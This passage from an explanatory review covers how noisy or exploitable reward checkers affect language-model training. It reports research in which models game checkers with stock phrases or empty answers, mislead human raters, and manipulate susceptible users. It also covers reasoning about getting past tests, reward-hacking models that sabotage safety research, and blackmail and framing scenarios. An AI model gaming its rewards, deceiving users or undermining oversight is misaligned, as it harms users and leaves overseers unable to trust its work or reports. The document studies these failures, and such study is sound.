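| 5% | 50 | 47.5 | 51% |
| 1% | 10 | 49.5 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 1 | about 50 | 2% |

In every row, at least 95% of the checker's verdicts are right. Those would be excellent labels for training a classifier. But most of the correct verdicts are rejections of wrong answers, and someone who keeps only accepted answers never uses them. When correct answers are rare, even a few false positives can outnumber them.

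More attempts don't solve this. If developers choose at random among the accepted answers, their chance of success can't exceed the share in the last column. At 1% accuracy, the chance of choosing a correct answer is 7.7% after 10 attempts and 16.8% after 100, and it then stays just below 17%. With a perfect checker, it would be 9.6% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100. A small search therefore does nearly as well as it would with a perfect checker, and the checker's errors reduce success much only when the search gets larger. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) set out an earlier model of this kind, with easy tasks, hard tasks and a checker that makes both types of error.

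Selection can also affect later training if developers use the accepted answers as examples. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses the same calculation to show that accepted answers are more likely to be wrong when the model is less capable, and notes that allowing many attempts per problem lets more hard problems into the training data. If the model can never solve a problem, the chance that at least one answer passes is about 19% with 4 attempts and 96% with 64, and any answer that passes is wrong.

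Selection fails here because each answer gets only one verdict, so a wrong answer that passes by chance looks the same as a correct one. This happens even though the false-positive rate is the same for every wrong answer and the noise doesn't change the ranking by expected reward. If the checker's errors were independent each time it ran, developers could check each answer again. When 1% of answers are correct, requiring an answer to pass two independent checks would raise the share of accepted answers that are correct from 17% to 80%, and requiring three would raise it to 99%. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) also distinguishes independent checks of one answer, which make the verdict more reliable, from drawing different answers, which is a search and isn't covered by the guarantee for repeated checks.

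Real checks are often far from independent. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. When checks share errors like this, a majority vote can leave a smaller share of accepted answers correct than a single check would. Suppose each check passes correct answers 90% of the time, passes a particular tenth of wrong answers 60% of the time, and never passes the rest. If 20% of attempts are correct, 79% of the answers accepted by one check are correct. A majority vote over very many checks accepts every correct answer but also every wrong answer in that tenth, so only 71% of accepted answers are correct. According to Iyengar, the vote does harm whenever it raises false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. The language-model judges met this condition on the mathematics problems, but not on a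 set of science questions.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. To see when this is true, we can write the proxy score $U$ as the true value $V$ of an output plus an error $X$, and examine how $V$ changes as we select for high $U$.

Suppose first that $V$ and $X$ are independent and Gaussian, meaning that both follow the usual bell curve, and that each averages zero. Then

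$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}\,u,$$

where $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$ are their variances. If the error has twice the standard deviation of the value, the fraction is one fifth. An output that scores 10 has an expected value of 2, and one that scores 20 has an expected value of 4. Most of a high score is luck, but a higher score is still better news. Under these assumptions, noisy feedback makes optimisation inefficient without making it counterproductive, which is roughly how the ordinary-learning reading describes it.

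Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. If $c$ is the covariance between value and error, the fraction becomes

$$\frac{\sigma_V^2 + c}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2 + 2c}.$$

They prove that true value keeps rising without limit as selection gets stricter, provided that value varies more than error does. They call this benign Goodhart because value rises even though the correlation between score and value among the selected outputs falls towards zero. The condition on the variances guarantees that $\sigma_V^2 + c$ is positive, and without it the fraction can be negative. For example, if value has a variance of 1, error has a variance of 4 and their covariance is −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so an output that scores 10 has an expected value of −2.5. This could happen if the reviewer tends to overrate the worst work, perhaps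 because its authors put their effort into presentation.

### Errors with heavy tails

The Gaussian formula also depends on extreme errors being very rare. A quantity has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the scoring program has a bug that affects one output in a hundred. The bug's effect on the score has no upper limit, and the chance of an error larger than $x$ is $0.01/x^3$.

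| Score needed | Chance that value alone reaches it | Chance that error alone reaches it | More likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.13% | Value, by a factor of 18 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.037% | Value, by a factor of 4 |
| 4 | 0.0032% | 0.016% | Error, by a factor of 5 |
| 6 | 1 in a billion | 0.0046% | Error, by a factor of 47,000 |

Asking for scores above 2 mostly produces good outputs, but raising the threshold to 6 produces outputs that set off the bug. Those outputs are no better than average because the bug is unrelated to quality.

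Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. They assume that value and error are independent, that value has a finite mean, and that the error is subexponential. This is slightly stronger than having a heavy tail, and it means that when two independent errors add up to something very large, one of them is almost certainly responsible. They also assume that value has a sufficiently lighter tail than the error. The chance that value exceeds $t$ must shrink faster than the chance that the error does, even after multiplying the former by $t^p$ for some $p$ greater than 1. Then

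$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V \mid U \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V].$$

Extreme selection therefore doesn't raise expected value. When the error is independent of value, selecting for a high score can't push expected value below where it started either, though the word "catastrophic" may suggest otherwise. Kwa and colleagues also prove that expected value can grow without limit if the independent errors have sufficiently light tails and value has no upper bound. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation also stays useful if value has a heavier tail than the error.

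Kwa and colleagues show that a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point, doesn't prevent the problem when the tail is heavy. Suppose the starting policy produces a certain output once in a billion samples, and a bug gives that output a score of a million. A policy that produces it once in a thousand samples gains about 1,000 in average score. The KL divergence is only about 0.013, the same as between a fair coin and one that lands heads 58% of the time. The other 99.9% of the policy's outputs are no better than before. With a heavy enough tail, some policy can achieve any average score at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, and this result doesn't require independence.

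Training may not find such a policy, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and divergence would grow together. They also found that two open-source reward models appeared to have light tails, although they couldn't search every possible text. A bounded reward rules out the problem, so the theorem doesn't apply to a checker that only accepts or rejects.

Yet the reviewer who approved the flawed patches gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so his errors could not have had a heavy tail. They did damage because they depended on the output, which can be enough to defeat optimisation. In another example from Kwa and colleagues, value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Outputs within one standard deviation of the average are scored with a Gaussian error that has a standard deviation of 2, and all others are scored exactly. The error averages zero at every level of quality,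 so the scores are unbiased. But a very high score is far more likely to come from a mediocre output with a large positive error than from an excellent output, so the expected value of the selected outputs falls to zero, the overall average. Rating each output many times would solve this only if each rating had an independent error.

Dependence between value and error can also push value below its starting level. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a case in which value can't fall below 0, averages 1, and tends to be small when the error is large. For one choice of tail, the expected value of the selected outputs shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/m^2$ as the required score $m$ rises, and is about 0.01 at a score of 10. With a lighter tail it shrinks faster, so the outcome in this case is worse. The result therefore depends on which outputs get extreme errors as well as how common those errors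 are.

### Corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that knows its rewards may be wrong. The agent moves between states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1, but it observes a reward that some unknown process may have changed. A household robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward. Returning to the shower doesn't average this error away, because the same error occurs every time.

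"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than one that knew the true rewards from the start. The paper proves that if every pattern of true rewards and every pattern of corruption is possible, no agent can guarantee less than half the regret of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image in which a true reward of $r$ becomes $1-r$, while the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it acts identically in both, and any true reward it gains in one is lost in the other. For example, a robot that observes a high reward in the shower can't rule out that this reward is genuine and the reward for baking a cake is corrupt.

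No designer would take every possible corruption seriously, so this result mainly shows that some assumption is necessary. The next result is more troubling. Even if the agent can reach any state and stay there, highly rewarding states are plentiful, and as few as two states are corrupt, some sets of possible worlds produce almost the worst possible regret, about 0.99 per step with 100 risky states. This holds for an agent that maximises observed reward and, under a mild condition on its prior beliefs, for a Bayesian agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. Both settle on the state that looks best, and neither can tell from its observations whether that state is corrupt. This is a worst case, but a policy that seeks high rewards also seeks states whose rewards are wrongly high.

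The difficulty arises because the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state while in another. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. Suppose there are two rooms, and the agent knows that at most one gives corrupt readings. With ordinary feedback, it observes a reward of 0 in the first room and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, both 0, or both 1. With decoupled feedback, each room gives it a report on both rooms. If both reports are "0 and 1", those must be the true rewards, because at least one report comes from a room that isn't corrupt.

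In general, the agent can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ states, where at most $q$ states are corrupt. With two corrupt states, five observation points are enough, because at least three give the correct answer. If the agent then uses what it has learned, its average regret falls to zero.

This supports treating the problem as ordinary learning, since better information solves it without a new kind of learner. But the proof assumes that corruption depends on where the agent observes from, not on what it observes. That assumption suits a faulty sensor, but a reviewer with a blind spot would approve the flawed patch wherever he viewed it from. Everitt and colleagues say that errors of human judgment probably need different assumptions.

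When richer feedback isn't available, the paper suggests optimising less hard. A quantilising agent chooses at random among states whose observed reward is above some threshold, instead of going to the one with the highest observed reward. Under the same easy conditions, if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, its regret is at most about 0.06 per step. The guarantee depends on good states greatly outnumbering corrupt ones, which may not be the case on hard tasks. If a checker passes 5% of wrong answers and a policy is right 1% of the time, a random choice among the accepted answers is wrong 83% of the time.

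## What happens when language models are trained on unreliable rewards?

In theory, a checker whose errors are unrelated to what the policy writes should slow training without changing its direction, but one that reliably accepts a certain kind of wrong answer can teach the policy to produce such answers. Since 2025, researchers have tested both claims on language models, mostly by adding errors to accurate automatic checkers.

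These checkers either compare a model's final answer with an answer key or run its code against a set of tests. They make mistakes even when no one adds errors deliberately. Rule-based checkers often reject correct answers, as Cai and colleagues point out, while language models acting as judges often accept wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* reports that on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, the rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The language-model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Its two error rates add up to about 0.5, half the total at which training should stop working.

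### Random errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B, an open eight-billion-parameter model, to solve short Python problems. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and each answer's reward was the share of three tests it passed. In the main experiment, the researchers chose some groups at random and changed every pass in them to a failure and every failure to a pass.

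The model scored about 0.49 before training and 0.89 after training on the true results. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score stayed within one percentage point of 0.89. It was 1.4 points lower at 25% and 2 points lower at 30%, where the model still made about 95% of its normal gain. At 40% the score dropped substantially. These are averages over three to six runs, and the true effect at 20% could plausibly range from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

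This fits the theory, because reversing 30% of groups reduces the average push from training to 0.4 times its normal size without changing its direction.

Errors in individual answers did more damage. With 10% of answers reversed one at a time, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.900 for the accurate checker, although only two runs support this figure. This may be because training scores each answer relative to its group. Suppose a group contains eight correct answers. If the checker reverses the whole group, all eight get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. If it fails just one, training penalises that answer heavily. After subtracting the group average and dividing by the standard deviation, the failed answer gets −2.65 and the others get 0.38 each. At a 10% error rate, 57% of such groups would contain at least one mistake.

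The table compares this experiment with two others that *Checking the Checkers* describes, one by Lv and colleagues on MATH-500 and one by Rad and colleagues on programming tasks. The last column gives the score after training with the added errors.

| Model and task | Errors added | Accurate checker | With errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, programming | 30% of groups reversed | 89.0 | 87.0 |
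| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Rewards reversed on 40% of questions | 75.9 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, programming | Error rates adding up to 0.7, mostly correct answers rejected | 20.8 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, programming | Error rates adding up to 0.7, mostly wrong answers accepted | 20.8 | 14.6 |

The tolerance isn't universal. In the experiment by Lv and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although the simple theory predicts only slower learning at that level. El Mansouri and colleagues, whose results the survey also reports, added random errors to several models' rewards, and performance fell by 0.2 to 30.7 points. They trained for a fixed time and left out clipping, a standard limit on how much one update can change the model. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points, so the training method explains some of the damage.

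Some naturally occurring errors have also done little harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined false positives in a test suite that developers already use. According to *Checking the Checkers*, leaky tests for basic Python problems inflated the training reward by about 8 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2. The false positives didn't become more common over 800 training steps, so the policy apparently never learned to exploit them.

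### Wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang (2026) argue in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that earlier researchers had overestimated how well models tolerate noisy data. Some had trained a model on mathematics problems with supposedly incorrect answer keys and found that it did nearly as well as with correct ones. Zhu and Kang examined 20 of the supposedly incorrect keys and found that 8 were correct. For example, a problem might have several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. They removed every key they could identify as correct, 16.4% of the total, and trained the model again.

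When trained with every remaining answer key wrong, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did 8–10% worse on standard tests than when trained with correct keys. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, as instructed. Training with random numbers as keys left it less accurate than before training. With half the keys wrong, five modified training algorithms, some of them designed to correct for noise, did about as well as the standard algorithm.

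A wrong key stays wrong every time the model tries the problem, unlike the random errors that Plesner and colleagues added. They drew new errors each time the model returned to a problem, so the same problem usually received correct rewards at other times. The wrong keys in this experiment were also a model's mistakes, which made them easy to match, so training could strengthen mistakes that the model was already making. After this training, the model was more likely than before to solve a problem on its first attempt, but it solved fewer problems when it had several attempts.

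"Destructive" fairly describes a key that is entirely wrong, but the damage was smaller at more realistic levels. When 10% of the keys were wrong, the average loss was 1.5 points. Some real datasets contain far more errors. Zhu and Kang found mistakes in 372 of 600 examples they checked from a widely used collection of questions paired with database queries. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. This result is probably a better guide to practice than results from artificial errors, because people made these mistakes in the course of ordinary work.

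### Why can random rewards raise a score?

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that even random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama 3 and OLMo2 models often gained nothing from training with random rewards.

Even extreme tolerance to noise can't explain this improvement. A student tolerates noise by recovering information that the noisy labels still contain, but random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct. If a coin toss decides each reward, the checker accepts half the wrong answers and rejects half the correct ones, so its error rates add up to exactly 1 and the theory predicts no systematic learning.

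Shao and colleagues suggest that the effect of random rewards comes from clipping. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and clipping limits how far one training update can move each token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4%. A token with a probability of 90% never reaches its upper limit, because that would be 108%. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but clipping limits increases more for unlikely tokens than for likely ones. The model therefore drifts towards the tokens it already favours.

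Qwen2.5-Math models often write their reasoning as code, without running it. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers written this way from 65% to over 90%. If this habit tends to produce correct answers, making it more common raises accuracy, even though the rewards don't indicate which answers are correct. Bringing out a skill that a model already has is called elicitation.

Another possibility is that the model had memorised the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It never did this on a test released after the model. When Wu and colleagues used newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model could not have memorised, random rewards gave no reliable improvement. *Spurious Rewards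 Paradox* (2026) likewise hypothesises that such training makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

Memorisation may not be the whole explanation, as Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that random rewards can help even when contamination isn't the cause. They believe that the problems they used for training weren't already in the model's training data. They suggest that a stronger model is harmed less because it produces fewer wrong answers for the random rewards to reinforce.

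In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this with newly generated arithmetic problems. They compared two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, when its developers had begun training it on more carefully selected text. They had each version write a set of answers, assigned the answers random rewards, and then trained both versions on each set, so any difference between the versions could not come from the answers or the rewards. The earlier version started at 2.5% accuracy and the later one at 13.5%.

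| Answers written by | Version trained | Average gain over 16 runs (points) | Highest final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same training, so the gain depends on what the model has already learned. In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. Accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but never rose above 23% without it. Neither the questions nor the rewards could have taught the model any mathematics, so the most natural explanation is that training elicited ability the model already had.

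The highest figures call for some caution because random rewards send each run in a different direction. A researcher can identify the run that reached 80% only by using the correct answers, which the rewards did not contain. The average gain with random rewards was only 4.5 points.

Gains from random rewards can make a noisy checker look less harmful than it is. If random rewards produce 21.4 points of a possible 29.1-point gain, only the remaining 7.7 points depend on the checker being right. If a noisy checker reduced the gain by 4 points, that would be about a seventh of the total but about half of the part that depends on accurate feedback. The result from Lv and colleagues may understate the harm in this way because it comes from a Qwen2.5 model on MATH-500. According to *Checking the Checkers*, of the 46 studies in its collection that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. A fair test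 would include a run with random rewards and use problems newer than the model.

### Errors that the policy can find

Researchers first saw policies exploit errors in the reward models used for RLHF. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) trained a model to write summaries and varied the penalty for moving away from its starting point. As the penalty weakened, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people liked the summaries more at first and then less. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reproduced this pattern with a large reward model in place of the human judge. Larger policies didn't overoptimise noticeably more in these experiments, which is some evidence that greater capability doesn't always make the problem worse.

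*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* directly compares random and exploitable errors. The researchers trained two models to add and subtract decimals, for up to 500 steps. They generated the problems themselves, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The table shows accuracy on new problems after training.

| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
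| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The models started at about 20% and 16%, so the checker that accepted "python" left them far worse than before training.

With "Certainly", the model put the word at the start of mostly correct solutions. Once every answer passed, all the answers in a group had the same reward, so training provided no further signal and accuracy levelled off. With "python", the model wrote something that looked like a program, then made up its output. Training rewarded this behaviour over ordinary arithmetic, and the model lost the ability to give correct answers.

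To predict which of these will happen, the researchers measure how good the outputs containing a phrase are before training starts. Suppose $S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain phrase $t$, and $A^*(y)$ is how much better output $y$ does than the others in its group according to a perfect checker. The conditional advantage of the phrase is

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t} A^*(y).$$

The value is positive when outputs with the phrase tend to be better than average and negative when they tend to be worse. The researchers repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases, including these four.

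| Phrase that guarantees a pass | Outputs containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage but led to opposite results. "Reason step by" was common enough for training to reinforce it, and the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" was rarer, and correct answers without it displaced it before it could spread. A small difference in how common a phrase is at the start can therefore decide whether training succeeds or collapses, even though both phrases fool the checker every time.

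The initial error rate was again a poor predictor of the outcome. The researchers changed the checker that accepts nearly correct answers so that it accepted errors on only one side, such as answers that were slightly too high. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the trained models were less accurate, particularly OLMo. They attribute this to the model learning from one-sided errors to guess consistently too high or too low.

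Systematic rejection of correct answers did much less harm. One checker rejected everything written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to fool the language detector by adding repetitive English words. Both then learned arithmetic. A policy earns more reward by avoiding this kind of error, so training encourages it to do so.

The researchers planted all these errors, but policies have also exploited errors that nobody planted. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment by Zhao and colleagues with a language-model judge that tended to approve answers with certain stock openings. Eventually 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the heading "Thought Process:". In another experiment, by Li and colleagues, a policy trained on mathematics problems collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly because it learned to give empty answers, which the judge passed. The other five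 runs used the same judge and avoided this collapse, so a single successful run doesn't show that a checker is safe.

### Misleading people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the same thing happens when people judge the answers. The researchers used standard RLHF to train models to answer questions about long passages (the QuALITY dataset) and to write programs (the APPS dataset). People then had three to ten minutes to decide whether each output was correct. The researchers already knew the right answers, so they could count the mistakes people made.

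Training made the models better at convincing people but not better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong outputs rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly both before and after training, and people always accept its correct answers. If they accept 40% of its wrong answers before training and 64% afterwards, approval rises from 70% to 82%. A developer who sees only the approval figures would think the model had improved.

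Nobody in this experiment told the models to mislead anyone. For the question-answering task, the reward function came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers, not from the people who later judged the outputs. The models had therefore learned ways to persuade people that worked on new people too. This fits Yudkowsky's claim that human raters err in predictable ways, but it doesn't show that the models understood the raters at all.

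The time limit weakens the result as evidence about what people can't judge. Some people might have caught the mistakes with another hour, which would make the problem tractable in Casper and colleagues' terms. But most human feedback comes from people with limited time, so the experiment is a reasonable model of current practice.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied models that learn from the ratings of simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else appropriately.

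A simple example shows why manipulating only susceptible users increases a model's reward and why this is hard to notice. Suppose honest answers get a good rating from 80% of users, while manipulative answers get one from all susceptible users but only 30% of the others.

| Policy | Good ratings from the susceptible 2% | From the other 98% | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 80% | 80% | 80.0% |
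| Manipulates everyone | 100% | 30% | 31.4% |
| Manipulates only susceptible users | 100% | 80% | 80.4% |

Manipulating everyone would be a terrible strategy, so a policy that can't tell users apart should stay honest. A policy that can tell them apart gains by manipulating only the few who are susceptible. This raises the overall rating by only 0.4 points, which would be easy to miss, and a random sample of 100 conversations would have a 13% chance of including no susceptible users. In this case, a policy that is better at telling users apart does more harm, much as the alignment-specific reading predicts.

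Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and using language models to filter out manipulative conversations. These measures helped in some settings, but in others they led to subtler manipulation. The study shows what a policy can learn from users with a known weakness, but not how many real users have such weaknesses or how easily a model could recognise them.

Later experiments on open-ended tasks have mostly used language models as judges. In one, described in *Checking the Checkers*, researchers planted eight biases in judges. Models trained on the judges' scores exploited six of the biases, after 68 to 478 training steps, and took longer to exploit those less closely connected to the task. In another experiment, a weak judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. Among the criteria it newly marked as met during training, the share it got wrong rose from 39%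 to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend.

However, a stronger judge isn't always enough. In an experiment with judges that reason before giving a verdict, the policy's outputs also fooled the more trusted judge that the researchers used to check the results. Models sometimes describe what they are doing. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reported that a reasoning model sometimes wrote that it intended to get past the tests without solving the task.

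### What separates harmless errors from harmful ones?

Whether a policy exploited errors depended more on whether it could find and repeat them than on how long it trained. The experiments were similar in length. Plesner and colleagues compared scores after about 250 steps, and the random errors in the decimal experiments stayed mostly harmless for 500. The checker that accepted nearly correct answers was passing almost everything by step 50. The policies that learned to give empty answers had mostly settled on them within about 170 steps, and a policy trained with another judge began to exploit it at around step 450.

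An experiment that finds no exploitation may have been too short. A run of 400 steps would have missed any bias that takes 478 steps to exploit, and the model might have learned to exploit two more of the eight planted biases with further training. The leaky Python tests caused no problems in 800 steps with one training setup, but they might in a longer run or with a different model.

Researchers could identify the harm in all these experiments because they had a better measure than the training reward, such as exact sums, more thorough tests or known answers. Without such a measure, a model that exploits errors in the reward can appear to be succeeding. If the errors are random, a developer who knows their rates can still calculate the model's accuracy from its approval rate.

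That calculation fails for the checker that accepts "Certainly". Suppose an audit before training finds that the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers. By the end of training, nearly every output contains the word and approval is close to 100%, so the calculation gives an accuracy of about 100%. Qwen's actual accuracy was 64%. The developer could discover this only by checking new outputs against correct answers.

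It's less clear how much exploitation depends on capability. The model that learned to write "python" had only 1.7 billion parameters. It didn't need to understand the checker, because it tried many outputs and training reinforced the ones that passed. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a version of Qwen that already followed instructions well, it never wrote "python" and learned almost as if the checker were accurate. But a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo collapsed just as the smaller one had.

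Few of these training experiments used larger models. *Checking the Checkers* reports an audit of 13 frontier models on tasks that required them to use software tools, with scripts grading the results. The share of attempts that exploited flaws in the grader ranged from zero to 22.3% across models. Capability alone may not explain the difference.

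## Can faulty feedback on one task change a model's conduct elsewhere?

A policy that learns to give empty answers fails at the task it was trained on, and anyone with correct answers can measure the damage. Noisy-label theory covers this kind of damage. Wrong verdicts on code patches should make a model worse at judging code patches, but the theory gives no reason to expect the model to behave differently when a bored user wants to chat. If faulty feedback does change how a model behaves elsewhere, a developer could know the model's exact accuracy on the training task and still miss the harm.

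### Insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues reported such a change in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flaws and weren't told about them. Afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers used the term "emergent misalignment" to mean that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds.

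Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe the two comparison datasets in *Conditional misalignment*. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the flawed code, but its users asked for flaws and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. Neither dataset made the model broadly misaligned. The second comparison is more informative because it kept the same flawed answers and changed only the reason for them.

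The size of the effect depends on the questions. The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that the team picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result and extended it beyond code. They wrote correct and incorrect answers to questions in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on the incorrect answers from any of these fields made it broadly misaligned, while training on the correct ones didn't. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtle errors, which a supervisor is more likely to miss,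 had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones, though partly because the grader set aside absurd answers, which models trained on obvious errors tended to give.

Training o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers also caused broad misalignment in several fields. The model was given no bad answers to imitate, so a faulty reward can be enough to cause misalignment. But the grader was deliberately wrong nearly all the time, so it poorly represents a supervisor who makes occasional, unintended mistakes.

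To explain the spread, Wang and colleagues broke the model's internal activity into components and looked for those that had become more active after fine-tuning. The most influential one is normally active on text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The researchers suggest that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, who would also do other bad things.

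### When a model learns to cheat

The insecure-code experiment used deliberately flawed training data. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic started from something closer to ordinary practice. They used reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that a model could pass by cheating, and they told the model, through its instructions or earlier training documents, which tricks were available. Models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the instructions during training described cheating as acceptable, models still cheated but didn't become more broadly misaligned.

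In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced this with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so honest solutions would fail. The model could still pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by detecting the test inputs and returning the outputs the tests required. By the end of training, the model used these tricks almost every time in the cheating runs.

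The misconduct score was the average of ten scores, eight of them from conversations with an automated auditor. In the other two tests, the model could blackmail someone to prevent the installation of a monitoring system, or frame a colleague to expand its own role. The average ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 across the five runs in which the model learned to cheat. It rose as cheating became more common during a run, and did not rise comparably in runs where the model never learned to cheat. Training on the same problems with the loopholes closed also led to less misconduct.

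Other attempts have found weaker effects. Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real coding problems. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test, though it became more deceptive and more willing to undermine oversight. In another replication, the open models Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS usually learned to cheat, but their misconduct varied from run to run, and most of the increase in misconduct came from the test about framing a colleague.

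The clearest negative result comes from training Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a wide range of coding tasks with loopholes that the models had to discover on their own. Both came to cheat often, even on some unfamiliar tasks, but showed almost no misconduct in tests where there was no score to raise. They weren't resistant to misalignment in general, because both became broadly misaligned when researchers fine-tuned them on examples of bad behaviour. The researchers' best guess is that reinforcement learning had taught the models a collection of tricks without changing their character.

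### How many bad examples does it take?

A supervisor who is usually right still produces some bad training examples. Wang and colleagues simulated this by varying the share of bad answers in a dataset of 6,000.

| Share of bad answers | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 300 | No misalignment in tests, but the component linked to bad characters is more active |
| 25% | 1,500 | Misalignment appears with health advice |
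| 75% | 4,500 | Mild misalignment appears with code |

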